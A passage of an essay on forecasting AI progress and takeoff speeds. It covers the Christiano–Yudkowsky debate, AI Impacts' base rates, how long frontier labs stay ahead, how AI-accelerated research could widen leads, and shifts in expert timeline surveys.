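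The way these advances spread fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. GLIDE preceded DALL·E 2, and several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. But Christiano's revenue forecast was less accurate, which shows that gradual progress can still far exceed a forecast. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, might be worth less than $10 million a year at first and then double in value every year. Starting from $10 million, that gives $320 million after five years. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Wiblin. If only a tenth of it came from programming, that portion would still be about 15 times Christiano's figure.

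Christiano also expected computing to get cheaper as competitors eroded Nvidia's profit margins. Instead, the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026. High demand may explain the increase better than a lack of competitors does, but the increase still shows that followers can copy a method much more easily than they can get the chips to use it.

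As an exception, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### AI Impacts: start from a low probability

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare in other technologies, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one from AI. The group later found jumps worth more than a century of progress in nearly a third of the trends it surveyed, but many of those trends cover long periods. If a third of trends contained such a jump at some point in 100 years, a given trend would have only about a 4% chance of one in any decade (1 −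 (2/3)^(1/10)).

AI Impacts then considers reasons why AI might be different:

- **Humans and chimpanzees.** Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems. Christiano gives the same reply. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small change in design that brought a huge range of abilities, so such changes must exist.
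- **Copying.** Once one AGI exists, its developer could quickly run many copies. But the copies would replace slightly worse software that was also running on many machines, unless the first AGI was already a large leap.
- **Thresholds.** Suppose a gun became 100 times as useful when its bullets exceeded a certain speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost 100 times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets might jump, but the value a buyer gets for each dollar might not.
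- **Self-improvement.** Feedback loops are common, and few become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything around them.

AI Impacts would expect more jumps if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. None of the best candidates meets that standard. GLIDE's ten-year jump in image quality is measured against a trend with only two data points. The first reasoning model was less than a year ahead of its trend, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was two to seven years ahead in 2026. These results give little reason to abandon a low starting probability of a jump. However, the history of ships and superconductors cannot show what happens when a technology does the research that improves it. AI Impacts says strong evidence of an unusually fast feedback loop would change its mind.

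### Forecasts for different fields should move together

When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Irpan concluded from that one result that AI could probably master every turn-based game in which both players see the whole board. Go was the hardest of them, so he thought nobody would doubt that a team could solve the rest if it tried.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of being general. If it is general, it has a 60% chance of succeeding in any given field within three years, and if not, a 10% chance. Before any results, the chance of success in weather forecasting is

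0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

Now suppose the method succeeds in robotics. The chance that it is general rises to 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%, and the chance of success in weather forecasting becomes

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%

The forecast for weather doubles without any new evidence from weather research. A failure in robotics would lower it to 15%.

Diffusion succeeded in robotics, protein design and weather forecasting within about three and a half years of the 2020 paper, but took about six years to match even small, fast language models at generating text. Reasoning training also improved results much more on competition mathematics than on software repair. After such an advance, forecasts for several fields should therefore move in the same direction, but by different amounts.

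Wiblin reports that the evaluation group METR and many others have found that AI improves fastest where it gets frequent feedback on whether it is succeeding. Programming is a good example. AI still struggles to run a business, where feedback is slower and messier.

Forecasters can also overreact because they hear about more successes than failures. In the example above, someone who hears about the success in robotics but not the failures in three other fields will be too optimistic about weather.

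### A sudden gain need not mean a lasting lead

A forecast should give both how much a model improves on earlier ones and how long its developer stays ahead, because the record supports treating these as separate quantities. The best models started below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and in the same year GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 70%. Open models matched o1 within four to nine months, depending on the measure.

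Companies can also gain a commercial lead without a comparable jump in benchmark scores. Programmers became enthusiastic about Opus 4.5 while another model scored higher on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, and Anthropic's revenue then grew extraordinarily fast. Forecasters would have missed this lead if they had watched only benchmarks, and might have thought Anthropic was years ahead technically if they had watched only revenue.

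This evidence comes from a period when several companies had similar chips, staff and knowledge. Christiano's argument about AlphaGo implies that leads should last longer in neglected areas, where a well-funded team may have no serious competitors. The evidence is therefore least reliable as a guide to a new kind of AI that most developers are ignoring.

### Quick copying says little about unreleased models

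Nearly all the measured lags begin when a developer releases or announces a model. Rivals can then test it, train on its answers and press their own managers to match it. If a company keeps a model for its own use, rivals may not know there is anything to copy.

A few of these episodes partly test whether other teams can match an advance without a release. Academics approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the model, but DeepMind had already shown them that it was possible. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and no other company announced a similar model in that time. The clearest case without a release came in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses, though both companies had exceptional resources.

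The data also leave out any model that a company has kept secret, because the comparisons include only models that developers eventually revealed. A forecaster can use the measured lags to estimate when others will match a public model, but should allow for a much wider range when the leader's best model is private.

### Scoring Irpan's forecast

In October 2022, Irpan correctly predicted that image generation and related work had at least two more years of obvious improvements ahead. Within two years, researchers had put transformers into image generators and added precise control over poses and outlines. In February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, which could generate video clips up to a minute long. Improvement continued after that, with GPT-4o's image generation arriving in March 2025. Irpan also estimated that the technology was about a third of the way up its growth curve. That now looks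 reasonable, although he gave no measure that could test it.

Irpan also predicted that the technology would reach the wider public in "about a year or two". Public awareness came sooner. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two months after his post, and a Pew Research Center survey in March 2023 found that 58% of American adults had heard of it and 14% had used it. But most of his post was about diffusion, which ChatGPT, a language model, did not use. He was right about public awareness of generative AI but did not identify the product that would cause it.

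Irpan was too pessimistic about models learning from their own outputs, which he suggested might be as hard as building general AI. By January 2025, DeepSeek had greatly improved a model by rewarding it when its answers were correct. Programs that check answers provided the missing quality control, at least in mathematics and programming.

Irpan's two main predictions were good, but neither was very risky. Many new technologies improve for two years after a breakthrough, and "obvious improvements" could describe almost anything. His more useful judgement was that diffusion models would be used well beyond images, because a forecaster who thought of them as an art tool would have missed their use in work on proteins and weather.

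### If AI does the research

AI that speeds up AI research could end the pattern of rivals staying close in ability. Epoch AI argues that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their competitors can. In April 2026, it described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

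Many people in the industry take this possibility seriously. The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as increasingly integral to research at these companies.

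In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Argon's model card lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, and puts the chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by the end of 2027 at roughly 30%.

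In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The term here means AI helping researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

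Both accounts could be true, because AI help can be a major factor in progress without raising the overall rate. Suppose a laboratory's models have been improving by 14 points a year on some index. If the remaining problems get harder and its staff alone would now manage only 10 points, AI help worth 4 points keeps the rate at 14. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it compares progress with an earlier trend. Google is shipping models quickly, with four releases in five weeks, but the versions mostly offer different trade-offs between speed and depth.

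Writing code is also only part of research. If AI speeds up one part of the work, the overall gain is

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − share + share / speed-up of that part)

If programming takes 30% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, research would be only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. So Anthropic's report, cited by Wiblin, that Claude writes 80% of the company's code does not mean that its research is five times as fast.

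A larger speed-up would not automatically let a leader pull away, because followers could still copy its discoveries. In the earlier illustrative model, the leader produces 12 points of research a year and the followers 5. The leader can use 20% of the followers' findings, and the followers can use 60% of the leader's. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the leader's own research to 24 points but raises the followers' only to 7.5, because they have weaker AI models and fewer chips. It also shows what happens if secrecy cuts the share that followers can copy to 20%.

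| Scenario | Leader's progress per year | Followers' progress per year | Yearly growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI speed-up, 60% copied | 13.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| AI speed-up, 60% copied | 25.5 | 21.9 | 3.6 |
| No AI speed-up, 20% copied | 13.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| AI speed-up, 20% copied | 25.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 |

With these invented numbers, secrecy widens the gap more than faster research does, and the two together widen it far more than either alone. A company that automates its research has a reason to combine them, because it can profit from using its best model internally before selling access.

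Faster progress also makes a short lead more valuable. A four-month lead amounts to 4.3 points when progress is 13 points a year, and 8.5 points when it is 25.5 points a year. Followers could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability nearly doubled.

So far, little public evidence suggests that AI research has let one company pull further ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, but a backlog of earlier research could explain much of the speedup. Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so any benefit may not be limited to one company. Better evidence would be a leading company that stayed ahead of its earlier trend while its lead over rivals, measured by the time between their finished models, kept growing.

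### How forecasters changed their dates

AI researchers began to expect advanced AI much sooner after 2022. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from a similar survey in 2022.

The wording of the question mattered even more. When the survey asked when every occupation would be fully automated, the date was 2116 (down from 2164 a year earlier). That is 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task better than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, and adopting them would probably take some time, but a gap this large suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

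Expert opinion on when AGI will arrive has shifted in both directions. Wiblin describes how many experts moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025, before the new programming agents reversed the mood. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would take another decade to work properly, and two months later compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Yet since September 2024, Epoch AI's index had been rising two to three times as fast as before, through both the disappointment and the excitement. Wiblin concludes that opinions have swung partly independently of technical progress.

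A panel polled in April and May 2026 still gave distant dates for a demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. The dates would be later if they also accounted for the chance that the milestone comes after this century or never.

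These dates cannot be compared directly with the 2023 survey's results, because the people and the question were different. The panel also answered before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appeared. The word "every" makes the milestone depend on the slowest occupation, so AI could transform programming and mathematics decades before the panel's median date without proving the panel wrong.
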